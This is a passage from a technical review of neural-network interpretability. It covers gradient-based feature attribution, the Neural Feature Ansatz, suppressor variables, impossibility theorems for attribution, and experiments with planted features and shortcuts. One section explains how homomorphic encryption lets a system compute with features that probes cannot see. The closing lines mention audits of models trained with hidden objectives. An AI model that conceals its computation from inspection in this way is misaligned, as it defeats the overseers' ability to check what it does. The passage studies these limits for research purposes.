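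The first layer multiplies the input by a table of weights *W*, and *W*ᵀ*W* has the same shape as *G*. Its diagonal entry for a feature is the sum of the squared weights that connect the feature to the neurons. If this entry is zero, the layer ignores the feature, and later layers can learn about it only through other features that correlate with it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' claim, the *Neural Feature Ansatz* (an ansatz is an educated guess about the form of an answer), is that in a trained network

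*W*ᵀ*W* ∝ *G*.

The ansatz also covers each later layer, with gradients taken with respect to that layer's input. Other work, such as *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), replaces *G* with a power of *G*, often the square root. If the ansatz always held, it would be a mathematical version of part of the premise, since the features that matter to the output would be the ones the weights select.

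Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular datasets, and the median correlation between the two tables was above 0.85. They also trained a network to recognise lipstick in photographs of faces, and it was 90.79% accurate. *G* highlighted the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22. This is convincing evidence that the network depends on the eye region, but it doesn't establish which property of the eyes the network encodes.

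Parity makes this gap exact. For *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ with four inputs, the gradient is (*x*₂, *x*₁, 0, 0). The squares of *x*₁ and *x*₂ are always 1, and their product averages zero over the four equally likely combinations, so

*G* = diag(1, 1, 0, 0).

*G* finds the two relevant inputs even though neither correlates with the label. It can also find the relevant inputs when the predictor has to learn the function. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) tested a Recursive Feature Machine, a method from Radhakrishnan and colleagues that alternates between fitting a predictor and using *G* to reweight the inputs. The method found the relevant inputs for parities of two, three and four features out of 50, from 500, 5,000 and 50,000 examples respectively. The hardness result concerns a *k* that grows with the size of the problem, so these findings don't contradict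 it.

*G* loses the relation between the inputs. The functions *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃*x*₄, *x*₁*x*₃ + *x*₂*x*₄ and *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄ all have the same *G*, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so *G* can't show which inputs are multiplied together. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) uses a standard theorem that explains why. Any function of inputs that are 1 or −1 is a unique weighted sum of products of those inputs. The influence of one input is the sum of the squared weights of every product that contains it, which, for a function written in this form, is also its diagonal entry in *G*. In one of the paper's test functions, the product *x*₃*x*₄ has a weight of 5/8 in absolute value, three other pairs have 3/8, and all other weights are 1/8. The influences of *x*₃ and *x*₄ are then 0.625, and those of *x*₁ and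 *x*₂ are 0.375. These influences rank the inputs correctly but don't show that *x*₃ and *x*₄ matter mainly as a pair.

The lost relation can be the only thing a layer encodes. For example, a layer with two neurons can compute (*x*₁ + *x*₂)² and (*x*₁ − *x*₂)². A quarter of their difference is *x*₁*x*₂, so the network solves the parity task. Its *W*ᵀ*W* is diag(2, 2, 0, 0), which is proportional to *G*, so the ansatz holds perfectly. But the first neuron is 4 when the inputs match and 0 when they differ, and the second is the reverse. The layer therefore encodes whether *x*₁ and *x*₂ match, but nobody could work out either value from it. The selected subset {*x*₁, *x*₂} correctly identifies the inputs the network depends on, even though the layer encodes neither of them.

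Another layer has the neurons *x*₁² and *x*₂², and the output is half their sum. *G* is again diag(1, 1, 0, 0), and *W*ᵀ*W* is proportional to it. But the inputs are always 1 or −1, so both neurons always equal 1 and the layer encodes nothing. Gradients measure what would happen if an input changed slightly, even though these inputs never take values between −1 and 1.

### How far the ansatz holds

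Some of the proofs in favour of the ansatz are weaker than they look. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove it for a first layer that starts at zero and learns from a single example *x* while the other layers stay fixed. Every update then adds a multiple of *x* to each neuron's weights, so both tables must be multiples of *xx*ᵀ and therefore proportional to each other. They also prove a version for deep networks whose later layers are random and infinitely wide. That theorem holds for any first-layer weights, including untrained ones, so it can't explain why training would select the right features.

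Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove something about training itself, but for linear networks, which simply multiply the input by one weight table after another. With two layers, *f*(*x*) = *W*₂*W*₁*x*, the gradient is the same everywhere and *G* = *W*₁ᵀ*W*₂ᵀ*W*₂*W*₁. If the layers start out balanced, meaning that *W*₂ᵀ*W*₂ = *W*₁*W*₁ᵀ, idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps them balanced. Substituting this into *G* gives

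*G* = *W*₁ᵀ(*W*₁*W*₁ᵀ)*W*₁ = (*W*₁ᵀ*W*₁)².

The first-layer table is then the square root of *G*, or the *L*th root with *L* layers. If training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the layers don't have to start out balanced, because the imbalance shrinks exponentially. In one experiment with five linear layers, the cosine similarity between the two tables rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 afterwards, where 1 means they are proportional.

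Nonlinear networks can violate the ansatz even when they compute exactly the right function. Tansley and colleagues use *f* = max(0, *x*₁) + max(0, *x*₂), with inputs spread evenly around zero. A network with one neuron for each term has the first-layer table

*W*ᵀ*W* = (1, 0; 0, 1), while *G* = ¼(2, 1; 1, 2),

where semicolons separate the rows. *G* has entries off the diagonal because both sensitivities are positive on a quarter of the inputs, and no power of *G* removes these entries. Yet the function only adds its two inputs' contributions. For *x*₁*x*₂, which really does combine its inputs, the same entries are zero. It would therefore be a mistake to read them as a map of which inputs interact.

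The agreement can also change while the network computes the same function. Tansley and colleagues add a third neuron that takes the sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ but has an output weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the output. *W*ᵀ*W* becomes (2, 1; 1, 2), and the ansatz now holds exactly.

In some networks, the relation between inputs is visible in the weights. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) studies small networks that compute logical formulas. It finds that inputs the network has to combine tend to connect to the same group of neurons. To detect "*x*₃ and *x*₆", for example, each neuron in such a group can compute max(0, *x*₃ + *x*₆ − 1), which is positive only when both inputs are on. Adler and colleagues can therefore read some formulas from the pattern of weights without running any data through the network. Most of their evidence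 comes from networks with a single hidden layer, but it suggests that the weights sometimes contain the relation that a list of inputs leaves out.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues explain why the ansatz works as often as it does. Suppose that training includes weight decay of strength *λ* and has converged, so that the gradient with respect to *W* is zero:

*λW* + (1/*n*) Σᵢ *g*ᵢ*h*ᵢᵀ = 0.

Here *h*ᵢ is the layer's input on training example *i*, and *g*ᵢ is the gradient of the error with respect to *Wh*ᵢ. Multiplying by *W*ᵀ and rearranging gives

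*W*ᵀ*W* = −(1/*nλ*) Σᵢ (*W*ᵀ*g*ᵢ)*h*ᵢᵀ.

This theorem is exact. Its formula multiplies a gradient by an input, whereas the ansatz multiplies one gradient by another. They show that for some predictors the two formulas differ only in how they weight pairs of training examples, and that the two sets of weights can be almost proportional. In a modular arithmetic task, a linear fit between them had an *R*² of 0.987.

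The formula has one term for every training example, but removing one example and retraining could change every other term, so the terms should not be read as a record of what each example taught the network. The theorem also requires some weight decay, and its formula correlates poorly with the weights until late in training.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues then construct data on which the ansatz fails almost completely. The target is *τx*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃*x*₄ with a small *τ*. Nearly every example is the input (1, 1, 0, 0), and on the rare others each feature is randomly 0, 1 or 2. The gradient on the common input is (*τ*, *τ*, 0, 0), so *G* is concentrated on *x*₁ and *x*₂. But the network must also fit the rare inputs, and computing *x*₃*x*₄ takes larger weights than computing the much smaller *τx*₁*x*₂. Most of the first layer's weight therefore goes to *x*₃ and *x*₄. With *τ* = 0.02 and one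 random input in 100,000, the cosine similarity between *G* and *W*ᵀ*W* was below 0.068, compared with 0.994 for the exact formula.

This dataset is artificial, but real datasets often contain rare, important cases. An investigator who calculated *G* from typical inputs would select *x*₁ and *x*₂ and miss the inputs that use most of the layer's weights. If the probing dataset contained only the random examples, *G* would rank *x*₃ and *x*₄ first.

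Large gradients can mislead too. Tansley and colleagues consider the function cos(*n*²*x*₁)/*n* + *x*₂. With *n* = 10, *x*₁ adds only a fast ripple to the output, and a predictor that ignored *x*₁ would never be off by more than 0.1. But the ripple is so steep that *G* ranks *x*₁ far above *x*₂. If *x*₁ is uniform between −π and π, its diagonal entry in *G* is 50, while the entry for *x*₂ is 1.

Some recent proofs address a different question, which is whether *G* reveals the directions that matter in the task. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, study labels that depend on a few weighted sums of the inputs. They fit a kernel predictor, which compares a new input with the training examples using a fixed measure of similarity, and calculate its *G*. They prove that *G* can recover the relevant directions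 from far fewer examples than accurate prediction requires. For instance, if the target is a polynomial of degree 4 in *d* inputs, accurate prediction takes about *d*⁴ examples, but slightly more than *d*² are enough to find the relevant directions when the degree-2 part of the polynomial involves all of them.

The theorem's error bound is useful only if the relevant directions spread over many inputs, so that no single input dominates. The function *x*₁*x*₂ depends on only two inputs, so the bound grows with *d* instead of shrinking. The theorem therefore doesn't cover sparse parity, although *G* did identify the relevant inputs in Boix-Adsera and colleagues' experiments.

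Even where the result applies, it concerns the task rather than the representation. A kernel predictor's similarity measure is fixed, so fitting the predictor to new labels changes what its output depends on but not how it represents an input. *G* may also fail to recover the target directions. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) proves that, for a predictor fitted to Gaussian inputs, the share of *G* in those directions can tend to zero, even when *G* is averaged over unlimited fresh inputs.

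### Suppressor variables

Similar trouble arises in less artificial cases than parity, such as when a model subtracts one input from another. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) described the problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, because brain researchers were treating the weights of trained classifiers as maps of where the brain carries a signal.

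Let *y* be the quantity to predict and *n* a disturbance. Both have an average of zero and a variance of one, and they are independent. The inputs are

*x*₁ = *y* + *n* and *x*₂ = *n*.

For example, *x*₁ could be the measured brightness of a skin lesion, which depends on the lesion and the lighting, and *x*₂ could be the brightness of a white card beside it, which depends only on the lighting. The best predictor is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which equals *y* exactly, so the weights are (1, −1). These weights make the two inputs look equally important, but *x*₂ is a *suppressor variable*: it carries no information about *y* on its own and is useful only because it cancels the effect of the lighting on *x*₁.

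The predictor does depend on *x*₂. If we mask *x*₂ with its average of zero, the output becomes *y* + *n*, and the average squared error rises from 0 to 1. A predictor trained on *x*₁ alone could do no better than *x*₁/2, with an average squared error of 0.5. An attribution method that selects *x*₂ therefore correctly identifies a dependence, but the selection does not show that the card's brightness is a sign of disease or that the output encodes it. Both claims are false here, because the output equals *y*, which is independent of *n* and so contains no information about *x*₂.

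Haufe and colleagues recommend converting the weights into a pattern that shows how the predicted signal appears in the inputs. For a single output, this means multiplying the weights by the covariance table of the inputs and dividing by the variance of the output. The covariance table here is (2, 1; 1, 1) and the output's variance is 1, so the pattern is

(2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0).

These numbers are also the covariances of the two inputs with the output. The suppressor's value is now zero, which is correct if the question is which inputs contain the signal. But covariance doesn't replace gradients in general, because it is zero for both inputs in the parity task, even though the output depends on both.

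| Output | Average squared gradient | Covariance with output | What the output encodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ − *x*₂, suppressor data | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | *y*, and nothing about *x*₂ |
| *x*₁*x*₂, parity data | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | Whether the inputs match, but neither input's value |

The suppressor example also shows a limit of every method that uses only a network's inputs and outputs. Suppose one network computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ in a single hidden neuron, while another first copies *x*₁ and *x*₂ into two neurons and subtracts them in the next layer. Both compute the same function, so any such method selects the same features for both. But only the second network's hidden layer encodes the lighting. To tell the networks apart, an investigator has to look at the hidden activations, for instance by applying the method to each hidden unit separately.

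### The impossibility theorems

In the cases so far, the network did at least depend on the selected features. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) argue in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular methods can't guarantee even that. Their main result covers attribution methods that are both linear and complete, the two properties that Crabbé and van der Schaar's construction relies on. For a network's output, completeness means that the feature scores add up to the difference between that output and a baseline output. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties.

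The theorem also assumes that the network could be any member of a moderately rich class of functions, such as piecewise linear functions with enough pieces. An investigator uses the scores to answer a yes-or-no question about how the network behaves near a particular input, such as whether slightly increasing one feature would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no rule for turning the scores into an answer can beat random guessing. That is, the probability of answering "yes" when that is correct and the probability of answering "no" when that is correct add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

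An example with one feature shows why. Consider three functions that all equal 0 at the baseline *x* = 0 and 1 at the input *x* = 1. The first rises steadily, the second climbs to 2 halfway and then falls back to 1, and the third reaches 1 halfway and stays flat. By completeness, the feature's score is 1 in every case, because a single score must equal the whole difference. Yet near *x* = 1, increasing the feature raises the first function, lowers the second and leaves the third unchanged. The score reflects the total change between the baseline and the input, and a rich enough class always contains functions with the same total change that behave differently near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the argument to many features with the help of linearity.

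The same reasoning applies to a hidden unit's activation. A high score for "ruler" would not guarantee that making the ruler slightly more prominent would raise the unit's activation.

The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete and does show the direction in which the output moves after a sufficiently small change to the input. It also doesn't apply to a class as simple as linear functions, where one can work out the sign of a feature's weight from the score, the input and the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question first and then evaluating the network repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it. For example, someone who wants to know whether a slightly longer ruler raises the activation can lengthen the ruler and measure the activation.

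It is also a worst-case result. It proves that the scores fail for some functions in the class, but not that gradient descent often produces those functions. The scores may still be informative about most trained networks, though only experiments can establish this.

### Computing on encrypted features

Suppressors lead an investigator to name a feature that a unit doesn't encode. The opposite error is to see no sign of a feature in a network's activations and conclude that the network doesn't use it. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) use homomorphic encryption to argue that this conclusion can be completely wrong.

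In a simplified version, a system has to work with a bit *a* and a random bit *k*, which serves as a key. It stores *k* in one neuron, and in another it stores *c*, which is 1 if *a* and *k* differ and 0 if they match. Each neuron is active half of the time whatever the value of *a*, and no weighted sum of the two correlates with *a*. The top-activating inputs of either neuron would include *a* = 0 and *a* = 1 equally often. Yet the pair determines *a*, since *a* is 1 exactly when *c* and *k* differ.

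The system can also calculate with the hidden bit. If it stores a second bit *b* in the same way with a separate key, it can compare the two encrypted bits to compute whether *a* and *b* differ. The result is also encrypted, and the system gets the key for it by comparing the two original keys. No neuron ever equals *a*, *b* or the unencrypted result.

This simple scheme handles only comparisons. Fully homomorphic encryption can carry out any computation made up of additions and multiplications on encrypted data, and decrypting the result at any step gives what the ordinary computation would have produced. Without the key, nobody can feasibly read the intermediate results. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that a system can compute systematically with a feature without representing it in any straightforward way, such as one a linear probe could detect.

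The argument is a weaker objection to methods that select input features than to methods that inspect activations. If the system's final, decrypted output depends on *a*, changing *a* in the input will reveal this, even if inspecting the neurons one at a time would miss *a*. Changing the key will not affect that output, so the same test will miss the key, although a neuron encodes it perfectly.

How much this matters for real networks is uncertain. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and they suggest that similar constraints may push trained networks towards simpler representations. The parity results also make perfect concealment less likely to arise through ordinary training, because a later layer would have to learn a relation between *c* and *k* when neither correlates with the feature it needs. But partial concealment can also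 mislead, and Lampinen and colleagues point to milder mismatches in trained networks between how prominent a feature is in a representation and how much the network uses it. They recommend starting from a full account of the system's behaviour, because behaviour that the visible features can't explain is a sign that other features remain to be found.

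## Experiments in which the features are planted

Such mismatches are hard to measure in an ordinary trained network because nobody has a full list of the features it has learned. Experimenters can avoid this problem by building the data themselves. They choose which features each input contains and how reliably each one predicts the label, train a network on that data, and then test what its layers encode.

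Planting a feature does not guarantee that the network will use it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes ground truth about the data, which is the set of features that determine the label, from ground truth about the model, which is the set of features that influence its predictions. Experimenters know the first because they construct the data, but they have to establish the second. They must also measure separately what each layer encodes.

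### What training keeps and what it suppresses

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made this measurement before and after training. Each image in their main dataset shows one of ten shapes, in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. They trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name one of the three features. Then they froze the networks and trained linear probes to predict all three from the upper layers. They trained the probes on images in which shape, colour and texture were independent. This prevented a probe from guessing one feature from another, which Rane and colleagues' probe did with borders and melanoma.

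Much of the encoding was there before any training. In networks with random weights, probes recovered colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. They were less accurate for shape and least accurate for texture, but well above chance for both. A second dataset contained images of large letters made up of small copies of another letter. From the same layer of an untrained AlexNet, probes identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by guessing. An investigator who finds colour in a trained network therefore can't attribute the encoding to the training data without running the same probe on an untrained copy.

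Training made the feature that determined the label easier to decode, unless it was already perfectly decodable. Training only partly suppressed the irrelevant features, which became harder to decode than in the untrained network but could still be decoded with above-chance accuracy.

Hermann and Lampinen then made two features equally good predictors of the label. In one version, every shape had its own colour, so the network could have used either. After training, AlexNet's upper layers encoded colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In two of the three layers tested, shape was even harder to decode than before training. When shape and texture each predicted the label, AlexNet favoured shape. ResNet-50 favoured the same features, and in both networks the favoured feature was the one that probes could decode better before training.

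This complicates claims about where an encoding comes from. Shape predicted every label in the training images, yet training weakened the network's encoding of shape in those layers. Someone who only searched the images for patterns might conclude that the network had learned to encode shape. When one feature predicted the label perfectly and a second was only correlated with the first, training usually preserved or weakened the encoding of the second. It strengthened that encoding slightly only when the two features matched in 90% of images.

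Networks can also rely more on the less predictive of two features. In another experiment, each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. Half of the list contained an easy feature, which a weighted sum can extract, and the other half contained a hard one, whether two particular entries differed. The network relied more on the easy feature, although the easy feature agreed with the label only 80% of the time and the hard one agreed 90% of the time.

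Probes could reliably decode the hard feature only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. Yet probes could recover the value of a single input from either half with about 80% accuracy, even when that half's feature did not predict the label. The two-neuron layer in the theory section encoded whether two inputs matched but neither input's value. In these networks, by contrast, individual input values partly survived, but combinations of them were hard to recover. A list of the inputs a layer encodes could therefore be accurate and still mislead a reader into thinking that the layer encodes the relation between them.

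### Two features computed equally well

In those experiments, features competed to predict a single label. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) removed the competition by giving each feature its own output. The simplest network in the paper receives 32 binary inputs and outputs two features of them. The easy feature is the value of one input, and the hard feature is whether the sum of four other inputs is odd (the parity task with *k* = 4). The two features are independent, and the network learned to compute both perfectly on new inputs.

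To measure how strongly a layer represents a feature, they calculated how much of the variation in its activations the feature explains. If *f*(*x*) is the feature's value and each activation has an average of zero, they find the weights *W* that best predict the activations from *f*(*x*) and calculate

*R*² = 1 − E‖*r*(*x*) − *Wf*(*x*)‖² / E‖*r*(*x*)‖²,

where E is the average over inputs. A probe runs the other way, from activations to feature, and can give a very different answer. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations 3*a* and *b*, where *a* and *b* are independent and each is 1 or −1 equally often. The variances are 9 and 1, so *a* explains 90% of the total and *b* explains 10%. A probe would recover both perfectly.

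The trained network had a similar imbalance. In their 2025 article on these experiments, *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues report that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard feature only around 5%. The network needed both features equally at that layer, since each output is a weighted sum of the same activations. The imbalance did not show in the network's accuracy on the two tasks.

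They tested several possible causes. One was learning order, because the network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later. When they trained the network on the hard feature first and then added the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. In the original network, the easy feature's share also kept growing long after the network had mastered that feature, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest.

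Another cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To tell whether two inputs differ, for instance, it can detect "at least one is on" and "both are on" and subtract, or detect "only the first" and "only the second" and add. These methods produce different activations, and in either case the final answer explains only part of the variation. Lampinen and colleagues therefore calculated how much variance all possible combinations of the four relevant inputs explained together. This alone left a large gap between the easy and hard features. When they also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance.

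How often a feature appeared in the dataset mattered too. In one test, the network learned two easy and two hard features. One feature of each kind was present in half of the examples and the other in a tenth. The network computed all four perfectly, but the rarer feature of each kind explained less variance.

To test the effect of position, they trained transformers, the networks behind current language models, to read a string of letters and report eight features of it one after another. They repeated this with 128 random orders. In the last layer before the output, features reported earlier generally explained more variance, even though the order was unrelated to their meaning. Position had little effect in the part of the model that reads the input. In a test with English sentences, features with many possible values, such as which noun was the subject, explained more variance near the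 output than features with two values, such as whether that noun was plural.

The direction of the imbalance is not always predictable. Simple convolutional networks trained to report the colour, texture and shape of an object represented colour most strongly, but ResNets represented shape most strongly, even though they too learned colour first. When the images contained three objects and the questions had only two possible answers, the ResNets no longer represented shape most strongly. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also slightly reversed the usual pattern in small networks when combined with Adam, a common training algorithm. This reversal appeared only at the end of training and did not occur in the transformers.

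A feature's share of the variance is therefore a poor guide to how much the output depends on it. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed this by changing the activations directly. They used their regression to predict the activations with each feature present and with it absent, then added or subtracted multiples of the difference. This could flip the network's answer about that feature on every test input, and only extremely large changes affected its answer about the other feature. The hard feature needed a smaller change than the easy one, though both outputs depended completely on their features.

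### How the imbalance misleads other analyses

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most, and researchers often keep only the first few to make a layer easier to inspect. In the network with one easy and one hard feature, a plot of the first two components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature had no visible effect on the plot. When Lampinen and colleagues removed all but these two components from the layer, the network still computed the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance. That accuracy rose above chance only when they kept at least four components. In networks that learned more than one easy feature, the hard feature appeared in even later components.

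Representational similarity analysis, which is common in neuroscience, has the same weakness. It compares two networks by checking whether pairs of inputs that produce similar activations in one also do so in the other. In *Representation biases*, a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Some networks trained on the same hard features resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy ones. In Hermann and Lampinen's image experiments, the average similarity between two networks trained to recognise textures was 0.41, compared with 0.62 between two untrained networks.

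Lampinen and colleagues found that most individual units responded to the easy feature. Even in units that carried information about the hard feature, the easy one usually explained more of the activation. A description based on the inputs that most activate such a unit would probably mention only the easy feature. Sparse autoencoders may also be biased toward the easy feature, since their training rewards reproducing the largest variations in the activations.

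In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) planted a feature that the top-activating inputs did not reveal. They trained a small network to classify white shapes on a black background as squares, ovals or hearts. In about 60% of the training images, squares were on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The six images with the highest scores for "square" were all large squares, and their positions did not reveal the pattern. Of six random images with scores near zero for "square", three showed other shapes on the left, the position the network had learned to associate with squares.

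The experiment used only six images and tested an output unit rather than a hidden neuron. But the result supports also showing a describing model some images that activate the unit less strongly, as recent automated pipelines do. An image with both the right shape and the right position could score high because of either, so it doesn't show which one the unit responds to. Images with only one of the two are more informative, and they tend to produce mid-range activations.

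### Testing attribution with planted shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task, such as a ruler beside a lesion. Finding shortcuts is a main practical use of attribution. Testing whether a method can find them requires a network known to use the shortcut, and even a perfect correlation between the shortcut and the label doesn't guarantee that. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) examined an earlier test on photographs of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal, and found that a network could achieve high accuracy from the animal alone, the background alone, or both. An attribution map that highlighted the animal could therefore have been right.

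Their solution was to make the original features useless. For a task with two classes, they kept each label with probability *r* and flipped it otherwise. A network that uses only the original features can then reach an accuracy of at most max(*r*, 1 − *r*), which is 50% when *r* = 0.5. They then altered the images according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image. When *r* = 0.5, a network that scores well above 50% must be using the watermark.

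They applied this to photographs of easily confused bird species, using five kinds of alteration: a watermark, blurring, noise, and changes of brightness or hue. They trained 100 networks, of which 70 were more than 95% accurate. Since these networks had to rely almost entirely on the altered region, nearly all of the attribution should have fallen there. None of the five attribution methods consistently placed it there. SHAP, the best of them, placed 69% in the altered region, but a random map would have placed about 40% there, because the region covered 40% of the image on average.

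The methods were often better at detecting a watermark's presence than its absence. If a network classifies an image as negative because the corner where a watermark would be is empty, the correct explanation is that empty corner. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks locate the watermark and default to "negative" when they don't detect one. Methods such as LIME, which alter parts of the image, can also hide a watermark more easily than they can create one.

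With text, they tested attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to a network's summary of a sentence. They randomly labeled beer reviews positive or negative, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in those labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network predicted the labels with over 97% accuracy, which it could achieve only by using these articles. But the articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

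They also tested networks that choose a few words and classify the review from those alone. The chosen words are sufficient by construction, much like Carter and colleagues' subsets. These networks selected the articles almost perfectly in the first test. In a harder test, only the articles in one half of each review followed the label. The networks still selected almost nothing but articles, but they often included some from the uninformative half and missed some from the informative half, especially in the version trained by reinforcement learning. A subset can therefore be enough for a prediction and still contain words that the prediction doesn't depend on.

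### Shortcuts that nobody is looking for

Zhou and colleagues knew where to look in each image, but an engineer checking a network may not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In their example, an engineer receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays from a hospital tag she hasn't been told about.

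They planted a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To check whether a network used the signal, they added it to images the network had not assigned to that class and measured the percentage that switched to that class. They called a network dependent if this percentage was above 85%, and normal if it was below 10% for every signal and class.

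An ideal attribution map for a dependent network would highlight only the tag. The table gives the average similarity between this ideal map and the actual maps for tagged images, where 1 means identical. The similarity should be low for normal networks, which ignore the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, dependent network | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dog photographs, dependent network | Dog photographs, normal network |
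|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

A tag that stands out in a map is poor evidence that the network depends on it, because the maps highlight the tag whether or not the network does. On the dog photographs, the two cases are almost indistinguishable, and the plain gradient even matched the ideal map better for the normal network.

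An engineer who doesn't know about the tag might inspect only images that lack it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of dependent and normal networks on such images, and concluded that the maps do not reveal the problem. Their numbers are less clear, because on hand X-rays the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the methods, which is weak by their own scale, so the maps did differ. But the engineer has no normal network to compare with, and a map of an image without a tag cannot highlight the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even on images that had it.

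The researchers also gave 200 people a dog-breed classifier and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. About half had trained a machine learning model before. For a network that depended on a planted tag, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with each of three explanation methods, so the explanations made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject it. Among participants who had been warned about possible shortcuts, the median fell to 2 with TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined, and stayed at 3 with the other two. TCAV's use against unknown shortcuts is limited because someone has to think of the shortcut before testing for it.

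*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also published in 2022, is more hopeful. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown shortcuts and argues that some may be effective.

### Tests since 2025

Newer methods have improved on some of these results. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) replaces the person who reads attribution maps with a gradient score for each class. It trained the same network once on ordinary data and once on data with a planted shortcut. The method flagged 79% of the datasets with a shortcut and none of the ordinary ones, but the test covers only the kind of shortcut its developers planted.

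Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a prediction to particular regions of particular training images. They report that this reveals shortcuts based on small patches that conventional attribution fails to expose. Their method addresses origin more directly than an ordinary attribution map, which covers only the test image, but it still traces the origin of a prediction rather than of an encoding.

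For language models, the usual test is to insert artificial words that predict the label, confirm that the trained model uses this shortcut, and check whether an attribution method ranks the words near the top. Bastings and colleagues introduced the test in 2021 and, according to Adebayo and colleagues, found that a method's success depends on the task, the shortcut and the dataset. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still considers the test important because human judgements about which words matter cannot show which words a model uses. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) notes that attribution methods often give different explanations for the same input, so an investigator who tries several may have no way to choose between them.

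*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies attribution to SAE latents instead of words. It uses 100 minimal pairs, which are texts that differ by one known edit, and checks whether a method ranks the latents that the edit changed above randomly chosen ones. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1. SHAP scored 0.79 when the edit inserted something and 0.52 when it removed something. The model's output moved in the expected direction for 77% of removals and 70% of insertions, so a weaker effect on the output doesn't seem to explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues' maps had a similar weakness with missing watermarks five years earlier.

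### Whether toy data say anything about large models

Most of these datasets are far simpler than the data used to train modern models. They contain a handful of features that the experimenters chose and often made independent of each other, whereas real text and photographs contain many overlapping features. The networks are also small. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might have different biases, and that their tasks lack the rich context-dependence of language. The reversal in ResNets shows that a pattern found in one kind of network may not hold in another.

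Some of the evidence comes from more realistic settings. The attribution tests on birds, dogs and X-rays used real images and standard classifiers, and added only the shortcut. O'Mahony and colleagues also retrained classifiers on two benchmarks of real photographs, using images from the middle of the activation range, which made the classifiers less reliant on shortcuts.

There is also evidence from networks with no planted features. Lampinen and colleagues cite work by Fel and colleagues (2024) on ResNets trained on ImageNet, which tended to learn simpler features earlier and to rely on them more, though complex features still played a part in their decisions. This agrees with the toy results on learning order, but it does not reproduce the comparison between two features that a network needs equally. Hermann and Lampinen note that ImageNet classifiers tend to classify objects by texture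 rather than shape, yet probes recovered shape better than texture from the convolutional layers of one such network. So after ordinary training, too, how strongly a network encodes a feature can differ from how much it depends on that feature.

The figures of 50% and 5% describe one small network and don't predict the ratio in a language model. But toy results can still refute the premise as a general rule, which is how it is usually applied, because one clear counterexample is enough. A method that misses a planted watermark in a simple classifier also needs independent evidence before anyone relies on it in a larger model, where the right answer is unknown. Success on toy data carries over less easily than failure, because a large model has many more features that a method could confuse with the right one. Experimenters can also plant features in large language models, as they do in audits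 of models with trained-in objectives, but each audit tests only a few planted behaviours, and the model's other features remain unknown.

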